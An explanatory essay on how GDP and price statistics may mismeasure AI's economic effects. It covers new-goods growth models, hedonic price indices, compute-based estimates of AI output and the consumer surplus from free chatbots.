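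Trammell also explains why GDP seems reliable even though it can behave like this. He imagines a long list of possible goods, in which the first grows 5% a year, the second 5/2%, the third 5/3% and so on. Each invention makes people better off, but an economy that invents n goods grows 5/n% a year in the long run. Even there, countries with a higher GDP would be richer than others at the time, booms would be better than recessions, and later centuries would be better than earlier ones. Economists trust GDP because of comparisons like these, but the comparisons do not show that the faster-growing of two possible futures would be the better one, which is what forecasters usually want to know about AI.

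The output of some newer goods grows faster than that of older ones. Semiconductor output, for example, has grown much faster than the number of concerts. But Trammell gives two reasons why an economy that invents more kinds of goods might record less growth. Researchers have to spread their efforts over more products, so each product improves more slowly. And where firms learn by producing, they may improve slowly at making a new good while it is expensive and they sell little of it. Both tendencies are plausible, but neither is strong enough to guarantee slower measured growth.

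### When every good explodes

In the examples so far, the new good's supply grows slowly forever. That seems implausible in a fully automated economy, so Trammell built another model in which the output of every good explodes, yet real growth stays constant.

The goods in this model become free one after another, each slightly later than the last. A good starts out very expensive and gets cheaper at an accelerating rate until, on a certain date, it becomes free and people can have unlimited amounts. Any one good can give only a limited benefit, as with food and music. At any moment, people take all they want of the free goods, spend their money on the goods that will become free soonest, and buy none of the others.

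When people first start buying a good, consumption of it grows extremely fast, but it accounts for almost no spending. Later, its share of spending is much larger and its growth is slower. As the good becomes nearly free, its growth rate soars and its share of spending falls toward zero. Trammell chose the equations so that share times growth is the same for every good people are paying for. New goods replace old ones in people's budgets at a steady pace, so the sum across goods, which is measured growth, stays constant.

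Trammell compares the goods to books. Anyone can already get unlimited free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

Real growth in the model is constant at 400% per unit of time, and the unit can be any length. If the unit is a year, growth is 400% a year, but if goods moved through the queue a hundred times more slowly, it would be 4% a year. The argument therefore shows only that real growth need not accelerate when the output of each good does, and it gives no reason to expect growth near today's rate.

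Trammell suspects that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. He cites the economist James Bessen's finding that several important kinds of goods took a rising share of spending as they became more abundant, then a falling share once people had nearly enough. When Epoch AI's Anson Ho asked how large these rises and falls have been, Trammell had no estimate. He thought it would be "pretty weird" if the effect held growth near today's rate indefinitely, but not crazy to think it might keep growth fairly low for a while as the world changed.

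### Steady growth from a steady flow of new goods

*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) develops a fuller theory along these lines. US real GDP per person has grown at a remarkably stable rate for almost two centuries. Growth models usually explain this by assuming that the quantity, quality or variety of goods rises exponentially. That assumption tends to require past discoveries to help new research by exactly the right amount. Horii shows that measured growth can continue at a constant rate without either condition.

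For measured GDP to grow exponentially when the output of no single good does, three conditions must hold. New goods must keep arriving, though the number per year can stay the same. Each good must become cheaper or better relative to newer ones as it ages. People must also spend only a limited share of their money on very old goods. Statistical agencies then find similar growth every year, because the mix of new, middle-aged and old products they compare is similar from one year to the next. Chaining these yearly growth rates together produces an exponential curve.

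In Horii's simplest model, long-run growth is

g = β × (ψ − ε)/(1 − ε).

β is the rate at which a brand-new product improves, ψ measures how much a product's past improvement helps with further improvement, and ε is the elasticity of substitution. The formula applies when ψ is above ε and both are below 1. In Horii's numerical example, β is 4% a year, ψ is 0.9 and ε is 0.8, which gives growth of 2%. The newest products improve 4% a year, the oldest hardly improve at all, and the average weighted by spending is 2%.

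The formula does not include the number of new goods per year. Horii simulates a permanent 10% rise in research productivity, which eventually leads to 10% more new goods a year. Measured growth rises at first but returns to 2% as the stock of existing goods also becomes 10% larger, which brings the ratio of new goods to existing ones back to its original level.

Horii did not design the model for AI, but it implies fairly clearly that if AI doubled the number of inventions and changed nothing else, measured growth would eventually return to its old rate. If AI also made each new product improve ten times as fast, β would be 40% and growth would be 20%. The theory therefore explains how a large increase in invention could fail to raise measured growth permanently, but only if products improve no faster once they exist. Horii also notes that the result depends on the model's simplicity. If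 more research speeds up the improvement of existing products, growth does rise with research.

### How this differs from late price data

People who say that statistics mismeasure new goods usually mean that price indices leave out the consumer surplus from a new product's first sales. Trammell treats this as a separate measurement issue, which a perfect survey could fix if everyone had the same homothetic preferences.

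His two-good example has no such surplus, because good 2 is just expensive enough when it appears that nobody buys any. The price index therefore omits no gains from the new good, yet growth still falls to 1.5%.

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell calls it a common mistake to infer from people's preference for modern goods that statisticians have overestimated inflation and underestimated growth. For example, official figures make real consumption in America today some multiple of consumption in Italy in 1500. Most people would much prefer what an American can buy today to that multiple of what an Italian could buy then, but this preference doesn't show that the official multiple is too low.

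An example from the Epoch AI interview shows why. Suppose horses were the only good that people consumed in the Golden Horde, a successor state of Genghis Khan's empire. They would always prefer more horses, but no number of horses would be as good as what a middle-class American has today. An index of real consumption has to double when the number of horses doubles. Whatever value the index assigns to modern American consumption, a large enough herd would exceed it, so a better inflation figure cannot make the index rank the two correctly.

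Horii asks whether readers would choose to live 200 years ago if they could have any budget they liked. For someone who would refuse no matter how large the budget, the gain since then is infinite when measured as an increase in budget. Horii thinks that, in this respect, measured growth tends to understate how much people have benefited from new goods.

### Is it still the Baumol effect?

In Trammell's argument, machines make everything, and the quantity of every good that exists today can grow arbitrarily fast. The usual answer to the Baumol effect, that the tasks that still need people are too few to hold back a whole economy, therefore does not apply to it.

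Jess Riedel, commenting on Trammell's 2025 post, thought the result was "still basically Baumol" and had little to do with automation or invention. Riedel kept the benefit function but made both goods available from the start, with productivity growing quickly in good 1 and slowly in good 2. People at first buy only good 1, and real GDP grows at its rate. Once they have enough of it, they start buying good 2, and growth falls towards the slower rate, although nobody invents or automates anything at that point. Even if automation sped up productivity growth in both goods by the same proportion, GDP growth would end up lower than it started as long as productivity in good 2 still grew more slowly than it originally had in good 1.

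Riedel concluded that whether measured growth slows depends entirely on the shape of the benefit function. People might someday lose interest in the fastest-growing goods, but there is no particular reason for that to happen when AI arrives, so the past should be a reasonable guide. If growth stayed low after machines had surpassed people at everything, that would imply something peculiar about what people, or whoever controlled the economy by then, wanted. Riedel expected that at least some would want things without an obvious upper limit, such as exploring other galaxies.

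Trammell was happy to call this a Baumol effect, but he did not accept that the timing would be a coincidence. He agreed that growth would reliably rise a lot if AI only made the existing economy run faster. But he argued that the advances that automate everything may also make good 2 possible, in which case people would start shifting their spending to it at about the same time as full automation. Riedel replied that automation normally means producing more cheaply what people could already produce in small amounts. The only product he could think of that requires full automation was a human artist's painting of a fully automated economy. Trammell then changed the post's title to mention new goods.

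Riedel seems to be right that the slowdown requires no automation, and Trammell conceded this. They still disagree about whether the goods that automation brings would differ from those people would have turned to anyway. Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, suggested one way they could differ. In the past, new goods have tended to need a lot of labour, as services do, and people have shifted their spending towards them. If the new goods that AI makes possible mostly need machines instead, their supply should grow faster than that of labour-intensive goods.

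One weakness of the two-good example is that people in it consume everything they produce, so nobody builds more machines. In a fully automated economy where people invest, the output of good 2 could rise with the number of machines, even if the machines never got better at making it. Real growth would then stay low only if something other than machines limited the output of good 2. In the interview, Trammell suggests an advanced product, perhaps something like nanobots, that takes many steps to create, each of which has to wait for the one before.

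Trammell wrote in 2025 that he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation. He added that they could just as well add to that boost if their supply grew faster than average.

### How fast growth might be after all

In his 2026 essay, Trammell gives two arguments for extremely fast growth. The first uses the model where machines replace people perfectly and the growth rate is s × A, where s is the share of output that people invest and A is the number of robots that one robot can build in a year. As a guide to how large A could become, he uses the octopus, an intelligent animal that can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year. He thinks robots could do better, because an octopus egg has to build a whole animal by itself, while robots could divide the work among highly specialised factories. Growth would then be one to ten million times as fast as it is today.

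The other argument is that robots could do what people would have done without them, but faster. If machines did everything at 100 times human speed, the discoveries and products of the next thousand years could arrive within ten.

Trammell finds both arguments powerful but not quite conclusive. The octopus calculation assumes homothetic preferences. If people instead shift their spending as they get richer, real growth is lower when they shift towards things that multiply more slowly and higher when they shift towards things that multiply faster. The argument from faster history assumes that machines can speed up every step, although some research may have to wait for earlier results. It also assumes that machines would follow the same path as people. They could instead introduce so many new kinds of goods that people became better off while measured growth fell.

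He estimates a roughly 1 in 3 chance that a good in fixed supply will permanently limit growth before it reaches ten times today's rate. His candidates include natural resources, historical artefacts, uncrowded beaches, private flight paths, aspects of government and the human touch. Most of these limits are in a sense optional. If a government banned people from working or renting out beaches, spending would move to goods that machines can make in ever larger quantities, and real GDP would grow explosively, even though people would be worse off.

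If no such limit appears, Trammell thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that growth will peak at no more than ten times today's rate. The middle half of his estimates runs from ten to a trillion times today's rate. Counting the 1/3 chance that the limit does appear, the total chance of a peak no higher than ten times today's rate is 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3, or one half.

These odds give only limited support to the claim that a transformation would hardly show in GDP. Ten times today's rate is about 30% a year, so the slower half of Trammell's range includes growth of 15% or 25%, which would be obvious. Two-thirds of the probability in that half comes from goods in fixed supply, the familiar Baumol effect. The remaining 1 in 6 chance is of slow growth after full automation, which could result from slow adoption or international regulation as well as new goods. On Trammell's numbers, new goods alone therefore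 have a fairly small chance of keeping growth below 30%, and a smaller chance of keeping it near 3%.

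## Price indices when AI improves faster than they can follow

The last two sections assumed that statisticians know every price and exactly what buyers got for it. In practice, they track samples of products that sellers keep changing, and when they miss a fall in price, they understate real growth.

### How agencies adjust for quality

Most price indices start from matched models. A price collector chooses a product in a shop, notes its price, and returns later to price the same product again. *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes* (Matsumoto and Stockburger, 2025) describes how this works at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which employs both authors and compiles the US consumer price index.

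The method works until the product disappears. If the replacement is essentially identical, BLS compares the two prices directly. If it is better or worse, BLS can estimate what the difference is worth and adjust for it. Otherwise BLS treats the replacement as a different product and links it into the index, ending the old version's price history and starting a new one without comparing the two prices. The index then leaves out any price change that came with the new version, and producers often change their prices when they introduce one.

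BLS has two ways to value a difference in quality. For cars, it takes what the new features cost to produce and adds a markup. For televisions, appliances and clothing, it uses hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to the price:

ln P = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here P is the price, each x is a feature, and each β is roughly the proportion by which that feature raises the price. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI*, β is 0.15 for long sleeves and 0.25 for pure cotton. A price collector has to replace a $20 short-sleeved shirt in a cotton blend with a $30 long-sleeved cotton one. With the new features, the old shirt would have cost $20 × e^(0.15 + 0.25) = $29.84, so BLS records an increase of 16 cents instead of $10. In another example, a $1,250 plasma television replaces a $250 set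 with a smaller screen and a picture tube. The regression gives an estimated earlier price of $1,345 for a set like the new one, so BLS records a 7.1% fall instead of a 400% increase.

Hedonic adjustment doesn't always lower measured inflation. For televisions, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the adjustment had small effects, sometimes raising the index and sometimes lowering it, and a strict matched-model index would have fallen faster than the published one.

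None of these methods suits AI very well. Suppose an AI company never changes a model's price after launch but releases a cheaper, better model every few months. If statisticians link in each new model as a separate product, their index will never fall. Hedonic regression could compare the models, but BLS re-estimates its equations only about every two years.

New kinds of product are harder still to include, because the sample has no obvious place for them. Matsumoto and Stockburger give smartwatches as an example. BLS replaces its sample of most products gradually over four years, so new goods usually enter after their early price changes. Korinek and McKelvey cite the economist Jerry Hausman's 1999 study of mobile phones, which found that leaving them out of the telecommunications price index had raised measured inflation in that index by about 2.3 percentage points a year. That is a large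 error for one industry, but if telecommunications made up 2% of consumer spending, it would have lowered measured growth in real consumption by less than 0.05 percentage points a year.

### A contract for $1,000 and a contract for $5

The choice between linking and comparing matters much more when AI takes over services that people used to provide. Suppose households buy 1,000 contracts from lawyers at $1,000 each, and the next year a model drafts nearly all of them for $5 each. Spending on contracts falls from $1 million to about $5,000.

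If statisticians treat this as the same service, its price has fallen 99.5%, and real output is $5,000 ÷ 0.005 = $1 million, as before. If they treat the model's contracts as a different service, they track two separate prices. The few lawyers who still draft contracts charge $1,000, and the model's contracts cost $5. Neither price has changed, so the deflator stays at 1.00 and real output falls to $5,000, although households have as many contracts as before.

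The effect on GDP also depends on what happens to the lawyers. Suppose contracts were a tenth of a $10 million economy and all other prices stay the same. Statisticians using BEA's formula would report the following growth in real GDP.

| Statisticians treat the model's contracts as | Lawyers find other work at the same pay | Lawyers stay idle |
|---|---|---|
| The same service | +10.5% | 0% |
| A different service | 0% | −10% |

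In both columns, the choice changes measured growth by about 10 percentage points, the share of spending that used to go to the lawyers. The error happens only once, so if the switch took ten years, measured growth would be about one percentage point a year too low for that decade. In the bottom right cell, the statistics show a depression even though households consume exactly what they did before.

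BLS's usual practice is closer to the second row. The agency treats the same product at a different outlet as a different good, so the index shows no price cut when shoppers move to a cheaper shop.

Generic drugs are probably the closest precedent. Statisticians linked generics into the price index as new goods, so the index missed what buyers saved by switching from the brand. Griliches and Cockburn calculated alternative indexes for two anti-infective drugs in *Generics and New Goods in Pharmaceutical Price Indexes*. For one of them, the standard index rose 14% while their preferred index fell 48%. For the same spending, the preferred index implies 2.2 times as much real output as the standard one.

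A model's contract may not be the same service as a lawyer's. A lawyer asks questions that the client hadn't thought of, and is liable for mistakes. If households consider the model's contract half as good, they pay $10 for the equivalent of one lawyer's contract, and real output falls by half. Some buyers likewise prefer the branded drug to the generic, and Griliches and Cockburn allowed for such differences in taste.

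Official prices for legal services do not yet reflect the $5 contract. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index* for the industry rose 7.5% between March 2025 and March 2026. A related series in the *Producer Price Index by Commodity*, published in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, rose 1% between June and October. Law firms may have raised their prices that much, but the detailed categories in the BLS index cover lawyers' offices, so they exclude contracts that households get from a chatbot.

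### Estimating AI output from electricity use

BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) point out in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that the tables behind BEA's industry accounts have no category for AI alone, though they distinguish three kinds of blade for powered circular saws. The economists say that until agencies collect data on AI products, statisticians would probably need private data to estimate AI prices.

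Korinek and McKelvey take projections of the electricity that American AI data centres use and work out how many hours of computing it supports, given the mix of chips. They then value each hour at the rate for renting that type of chip. This gives spending of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. These are imputed rents, so a company that runs its own chips counts as paying the market rate for them. They also assume that each chip's rental rate stays constant.

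As a check, they separately estimated spending growth from worldwide chip sales. This gave 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025, compared with 145% and 142% in the American series. They consider the two methods consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage, though the 2024 figures are far apart.

Korinek and McKelvey next remove price changes. They assume that half the computing goes to inference, which means running finished models for users. They measure the price of inference with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models. They sort models into tiers by benchmark performance and track the price of the cheapest model in each tier. A new tier enters the index the month after it first appears.

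AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. The price per token at a given level of performance falls 97% a year, or 35-fold. But models' answers to benchmark questions have been getting about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer falls only 16-fold, which is the 94% decline in the index. The other half of the computing goes to training and research, for which the index uses an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two-thirds a year.

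| Growth in the US AI economy | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | 145% | 142% |
| Physical computing | 212% | 214% |
| Inference, adjusted for quality | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Training, adjusted for quality | 782% | 788% |
| All AI production, adjusted for quality | 2,290% | 2,271% |

The last row is the average of the two rows above it, weighted by spending. BEA's formula would give about 1,750% for 2025, because it also accounts for the lower year-end prices.

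### Other estimates of the price decline

Epoch AI has since published a similar figure in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. An index that tracked each model's price separately would have missed nearly all of this drop, unless OpenAI had cut the older model's price.

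Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a 5- to 10-fold fall each year, and cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found annual falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance.

Part of the variation comes from timing. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Korinek and McKelvey's index picks up most of the early fall because new tiers enter after a month. If BLS first priced a model two years after its release, even a perfect comparison from then on would miss the steepest part of the decline.

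In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall in price came from investors subsidising users. Subsidies matter less for a price index, which is meant to record what buyers pay, though prices could rise again when the subsidies end. Korinek and McKelvey also cite evidence that AI companies earn modest positive margins on inference. Another commenter argued that completing a real piece of work also takes retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and that its full cost probably falls much more slowly. In the contract example, if a lawyer charged $150 to review the model's $5 draft, the price of a usable contract would fall 84.5% instead of 99.5%.

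### What AI output would add if all of it were final

Suppose all American AI output went to final buyers in 2025, so that GDP counted all of it. On Korinek and McKelvey's figures, AI spending rose from about 0.31% of GDP in 2024 to 0.71% in 2025, and real AI output grew 24-fold. AI's contribution to GDP growth depends heavily on how statisticians weight that output.

| Weights | Contribution to 2025 growth |
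|---|---|
| The previous year's spending share | 7.0 points |
| BEA's formula, applied once for the whole year | 3.8 points |
| The average of the two years' shares | 1.6 points |
| BEA's formula, applied every quarter to steady growth | 1.6 points |

The first row is 0.31% × 2,271%. The third uses a Törnqvist index, which multiplies the average spending share by growth in logarithms, or 0.51% × ln(23.7). The two formulas usually give similar results, but not when output grows 24-fold in a year. The first row values all the new output at 2024 prices, although buyers didn't pay those prices for most of it. Calculating growth in smaller steps reduces that problem, so the third row's 1.6 points is more sensible.

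Korinek and McKelvey's own upper bound is 4 points for 2025 and 2 points for 2024, presumably from BEA's formula with yearly steps. Even 1.6 points overstates the error, because the published figures already include part of it. If the official index showed no change in AI prices, the 2.4-fold rise in spending alone would contribute about 0.5 points, leaving an error of a little over one point.

With averaged weights, the exact speed of the price decline matters little. If inference prices fell only 5-fold a year, the low end of the range in *The Price of Progress*, the contribution would drop from 1.6 points to 1.2.

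### Why most of it adds nothing directly

Businesses buy much of AI inference as an input to other products, so errors in its price cancel out of GDP, just as errors in the price of a bakery's flour do. If a builder uses a model instead of a lawyer to draft the contract for a house, real GDP rises only if the builder makes more or better houses, or if the lawyer produces something else.

Training differs because national accounts already count research and development as investment, which is part of GDP, and Korinek and McKelvey treat model training the same way. If only the training half of AI output were final output, its contribution in 2025 would be about 0.6 points with averaged weights. Paid consumer subscriptions are also final output, but free chatbots have no price for the index to track.

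Korinek and McKelvey expect errors in measuring AI to become a bigger problem for headline GDP, though they don't claim that the errors matter much today. Their reason is that earlier technologies, such as semiconductors, made workers more productive, whereas AI may replace them. If it does, the important comparison would be between the price of AI and human wages, rather than between the prices of successive models. Statisticians would face the choice about the lawyer's contract in one service after another, and linking could hide large savings even if the index of token prices were perfect.

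### Is a higher benchmark score worth more?

All these price estimates assume that two models with the same benchmark score are equally useful, which may not be true, especially if companies tune cheap models to do well on tests. According to a November 2026 entry in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard it expects of employees. This is one employer's experience, but it suggests that a model can do very well on benchmarks and still leave people with work to do.

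Conversable Economist objects that hedonic adjustments describe what producers make, not how much buyers value it, and that beyond a certain point, extra speed or power may be worth little to users.

The objection holds for the 2,000% growth in AI output but is weaker for the contribution to GDP. If buyers find each additional answer less useful, they will buy more only at lower prices, and frequently updated weights take those lower prices into account. That is largely why the contribution in the illustration falls from 7 points to 1.6. Updated weights don't correct for a misleading benchmark. If last year's expensive model did useful work that this year's cheap model with the same score can't do, the quality-adjusted price of AI has fallen by less than the index shows.

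### An economy of machines

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a separate "AI GDP", which would make the AI sector visible even when its output is an intermediate good. They imagine all the data centres and AI laboratories on an island that buys electricity and labour from the human economy and sells it AI services. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. Chips and new data centres count as imported investment, so their arrival leaves the island's GDP unchanged.

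For 2025, they estimate $110 billion of training and $164 billion of revenue from AI services. The revenue figure assumes that companies charge 1.5 times what the computing costs. After subtracting $12 billion for power and $11 billion for labour, AI GDP is $251 billion, about the revenue of America's scheduled passenger airlines. Combining the island with the human economy would give ordinary GDP, because the island's exports and the human economy's matching imports would cancel out.

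Real AI GDP grew 2,658% in 2025. In 2023 dollars, it rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, more than the entire US economy produced in 2023. Buyers would never have paid 2023 prices for that many answers, so the $31 trillion is a poor measure of what AI is worth. Wentworth's figures at 1960 prices are distorted in the same way. The growth rate is more useful, as a sign of how fast the capacity to do AI work is expanding. Korinek and McKelvey think finance ministries will need such information if AI starts to replace the wages they tax, and that central banks could otherwise be slow to notice a sudden acceleration.

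BEA could take the more modest step of creating a satellite account for AI within the existing rules. Satellite accounts gather the parts of an activity that are scattered across industries, and BEA already publishes them for tourism and the digital economy, among others. Highfill and colleagues say statisticians would first have to define AI, then use outside data to separate AI chips, software and research from everything else in their categories. Company accounts and commercial databases could help, but new government surveys would take many years.

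### Services that statisticians value at cost

Governments are an exception to the rule about intermediate goods. Nobody pays a market price for the work of a tax office or a state school, so national accountants value it at the cost of providing it, including wages and supplies. If they also measure its real growth by the growth in its inputs, greater efficiency cannot raise the measured growth.

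Suppose a tax office employs 100 clerks at $60,000 a year each to process a million returns annually. AI costing $500,000 a year then lets 50 clerks do the same work. Costs fall from $6 million to $3.5 million, so at unchanged wages and prices, statisticians report that real output fell 42%, although the office still processes a million returns. If the office instead keeps all its clerks and processes two million returns, they report an 8% increase, which reflects only the added cost of the AI.

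A better price index for AI could even make the statistics less accurate. Suppose the smaller office keeps spending $500,000 on AI while the quality-adjusted price of AI falls 16-fold. Statisticians would then count 16 times as much AI among the office's inputs. With averaged weights, they would report growth of almost 50%, even if the office processed no more returns.

Some countries avoid part of the problem by counting what public services do, such as the number of treatments given or pupils taught. Britain measures much of its public health care and education this way, and a 2005 review by the economist Tony Atkinson encouraged it to go further. European Union rules require member states to measure these services by output. The United States still measures most government output by its inputs, and nearly all countries do so for defence and general administration, where it is hard to decide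 what to count.

Counting treatments or pupils also misses improvements in quality. If an AI tutor helps each child learn twice as much, the number of pupils stays the same. Measuring private health care poses a similar problem, even though it has market prices. Matsumoto and Stockburger cite research finding that medical prices, adjusted for patients' health outcomes, may have fallen over time. Without that adjustment, the statistics would show no increase in real output for a hospital that used AI to save more patients at the same price per treatment.

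## Free AI services, consumer surplus and work done at home

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing, so statisticians have no price to adjust, as they do for hospitals and law firms. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites figures for May 2025 of about 15.5 million subscribers to ChatGPT's standard plan and 400 million weekly users, so roughly 96% of users had the free version.

### What a price leaves out

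Suppose 100 people could use a chatbot. The person who values it most would pay $100 a month for it, the next $99, and so on down to almost nothing. Economists call this schedule a demand curve. If the company charges $20, about 80 people subscribe and pay about $1,600 a month in total, which GDP includes. But the first subscriber gets something worth $100 to them for $20, and nearly all the others also value the chatbot at more than they pay. The total of these differences, called consumer surplus, is about ½ × 80 × $80 = $3,200 a month, which GDP doesn't include.

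If the company makes the chatbot free, all 100 people use it. Consumer surplus rises to ½ × 100 × $100 = $5,000, while GDP falls by $1,600. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson 2025) gives Wikipedia's replacement of paid encyclopedias as a real example. Users gain $1,800, but society gains only $200, the value of the chatbot to the 20 new users. The other $1,600 is money that the company used to receive.

Companies often fund free services with advertising, but that doesn't put the services into GDP. *Measuring the “Free” Digital Economy Within the GDP and Productivity Accounts* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2017) illustrates this with an example. A hundred households each spend $8 on soap and $2 on tickets to an online show, so GDP is $1,000. Then the soap maker pays the entertainer $200 to mention soap during the show, cuts its other selling costs by the same amount, and the show becomes free. Households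 get the same soap and show, but GDP drops to $800 because the show is now an intermediate good, like the flour a bakery buys.

A better free service adds to GDP only if it brings in more advertising money, as Digitopoly's *The Value of Free in GDP* (2017) points out about search engines. Advertisers pay for the number of people who see an advertisement, regardless of how much those people like the service.

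### Asking people what they would need to be paid

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and their co-authors have proposed a companion to GDP called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits). They measure the benefit of a free product by the smallest payment users would take to give it up, known as their willingness to accept.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, offered 2,885 American Facebook users a single choice between keeping the service and giving it up for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $1,000. The researchers told participants that they would enforce one choice in 200, and they checked whether those they paid stayed logged out. This gave participants a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted $42 a month, or about $506 a year. Multiplying the annual figure by 202 million American users gives $102 billion for 2017.

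Adding this sum to GDP raises growth between 2003, just before Facebook's launch, and 2017 by 0.05 percentage points a year. A second method estimates consumer surplus, which also requires the price at which nobody would have used Facebook. The researchers' preferred estimate of that price adds 0.11 points a year. Setting it at twice the median valuation reduces the addition to 0.01 points, while including the answers to the $1 and $1,000 offers when estimating it increases the addition to about 0.37 points. The result for one product from one survey therefore varies almost 40-fold, depending on what is assumed about the people who value Facebook most.

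The estimate for smartphone cameras was much larger. In a laboratory study at a Dutch university, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that counting what users gained from better phone cameras would add about 0.63 percentage points a year to growth. When a phone includes a camera at no extra charge, people stop buying separate cameras, so GDP falls by the price of a camera and consumer surplus rises by the same amount. Makers shipped 121 million digital cameras in 2010 and 24 million in 2016, while the number of photos people took multiplied. A laboratory sample of students is a weak basis for a national figure, but the mechanism is clear enough.

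Adding up such valuations can understate the total when services are substitutes. Someone might want $30 to give up either of two map services, but far more than $60 to lose both. Brynjolfsson reports a preliminary total of $900 a month, about 18% of average American income, for 24 categories of digital product. This total allows for substitutes within a category but not between categories. Valuations also include use that people regret. Brynjolfsson cites research attributing 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control.

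Paid goods create consumer surplus too. In the same surveys, people put some of their highest values on electricity and running water, and they pay far less for these than they would be willing to. An index that adds surplus only for free products will make an economy that gives more products away look too well off compared with one that sells them cheaply.

### What people say generative AI is worth

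Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked users of tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the same kind of question. They made each person one hypothetical offer, between $1 and $500, to give up all such tools for a month.

| Survey | Average value a month | Median value a month | US users | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98.00 | $3.39 | 99 million | $116 billion |
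| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115 million | $172 billion |

The annual total is the average monthly value per user times the number of users times 12. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated $97 billion for 2024, compared with American revenue of about $7 billion. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest figure, $183 billion for July 2026, up 58% in a year. The increase since March came from new users, as the value per user fell slightly.

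The average is more than ten times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. The average also depends on the survey's upper limit. In March 2026, 12% of users refused even $500, and the calculation ignores any value above that. On the curve that Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted to the answers, raising the limit to $1,000 would increase the average to about $200, and raising it further would keep increasing the average without bound. The median doesn't depend on the limit, and the researchers used it to value Facebook. By the median, generative AI was worth about $16 billion a year in March 2026, compared with $172 billion by the average.

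Even the median varies widely between surveys. Brynjolfsson's 2025 slides give $25 a month for ChatGPT alone, from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025. A smaller survey by the same team in December 2024 gave $0.52 for all AI tools combined. The rise since then could be real, because the tools improved, but its size is unknown.

The effect on growth is modest even if the highest published total is right. The rise from $116 billion to $183 billion is $67 billion, or about 0.2% of America's roughly $31 trillion GDP, so counting all of it would have added about 0.2 percentage points to growth that year.

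### Valuing free content at what it costs

Nakamura and colleagues fit free content into the existing accounts by treating it as barter, in which households watch advertisements in return for entertainment or information. In the soap example, they record households as paying $200 for the show and earning $200 for watching the advertisement, which adds the missing $200 to GDP. They value content at its production cost because nobody observes its price. Free content used by a business counts as an intermediate good and leaves nominal GDP unchanged.

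Counting free content this way would have added 0.033 percentage points a year to nominal GDP growth in 1995–2014 and 0.080 points to real growth. Real growth rises more because the estimated price of online content fell by about 11% a year. From 2005 to 2015, real growth would have been 1.53% a year instead of 1.42%. The figures would have been slightly higher if free newspapers and other print hadn't declined while digital content grew.

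These numbers are small partly because a free service can cost very little to provide to each user. If a map costs a company $1 a year per user, and each user would want $100 to give it up, Nakamura and colleagues count $1 and GDP-B counts $100. Both are valid measures of different things. GDP values bread at its price, even if the buyer would have paid more. The cost method shows how much larger GDP would be if it treated free content in roughly the same way, while the surveys show how much worse off people would be without that content.

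Another method, described in The Productivity Institute's *Measuring the value of free digital goods*, values free services at the price of their paid "premium" versions. In the March 2026 survey, about three-quarters of AI users had no paid subscription. At $20 a month, a common price for a basic plan, their free use would be worth about $21 billion a year, although the free version is usually worse. Researchers have also valued free services by the time people spend on them, which gives far larger sums. If the 240 hours a year that an average American user spent on Facebook were worth $20 an hour, the total would be $970 billion, over nine times the survey estimate.

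The cost method might give a much larger number for AI than it did for older content, because the price of AI falls much faster than 11% a year. The averaged weights that gave 1.6 points for all American AI output in 2025 give a little under one point for inference alone. That would be the addition to real growth if companies had given all their inference to households for free, but businesses use much of it.

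### When paid work moves into the home

So far, free services have been things like search engines, which few people used to pay for. A chatbot can also do work that households used to pay someone to do.

Suppose that in an economy with a GDP of $10 billion, a million households each pay a tax adviser $300 a year. The next year, they all prepare their own returns with a free chatbot. Other prices stay the same, and the returns are just as good.

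| | Before | After, if advisers stay idle | After, if advisers find other work at the same pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed tax returns | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Spending on tax advice | $0.3 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Spending on everything else | $9.7 billion | $9.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| GDP | $10.0 billion | $9.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| What people consume, at the old prices | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $10.3 billion |

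In both cases, GDP growth is too low by 3 percentage points. As in the example of the lawyers' contracts, this error equals the share of spending that used to go to the advisers. If the advisers stay idle, they lose as much income as their clients save. Clients also spend time preparing their returns, which reduces their gain. If a client spends two hours on a return and values each hour at $20, the gain is $260 instead of $300.

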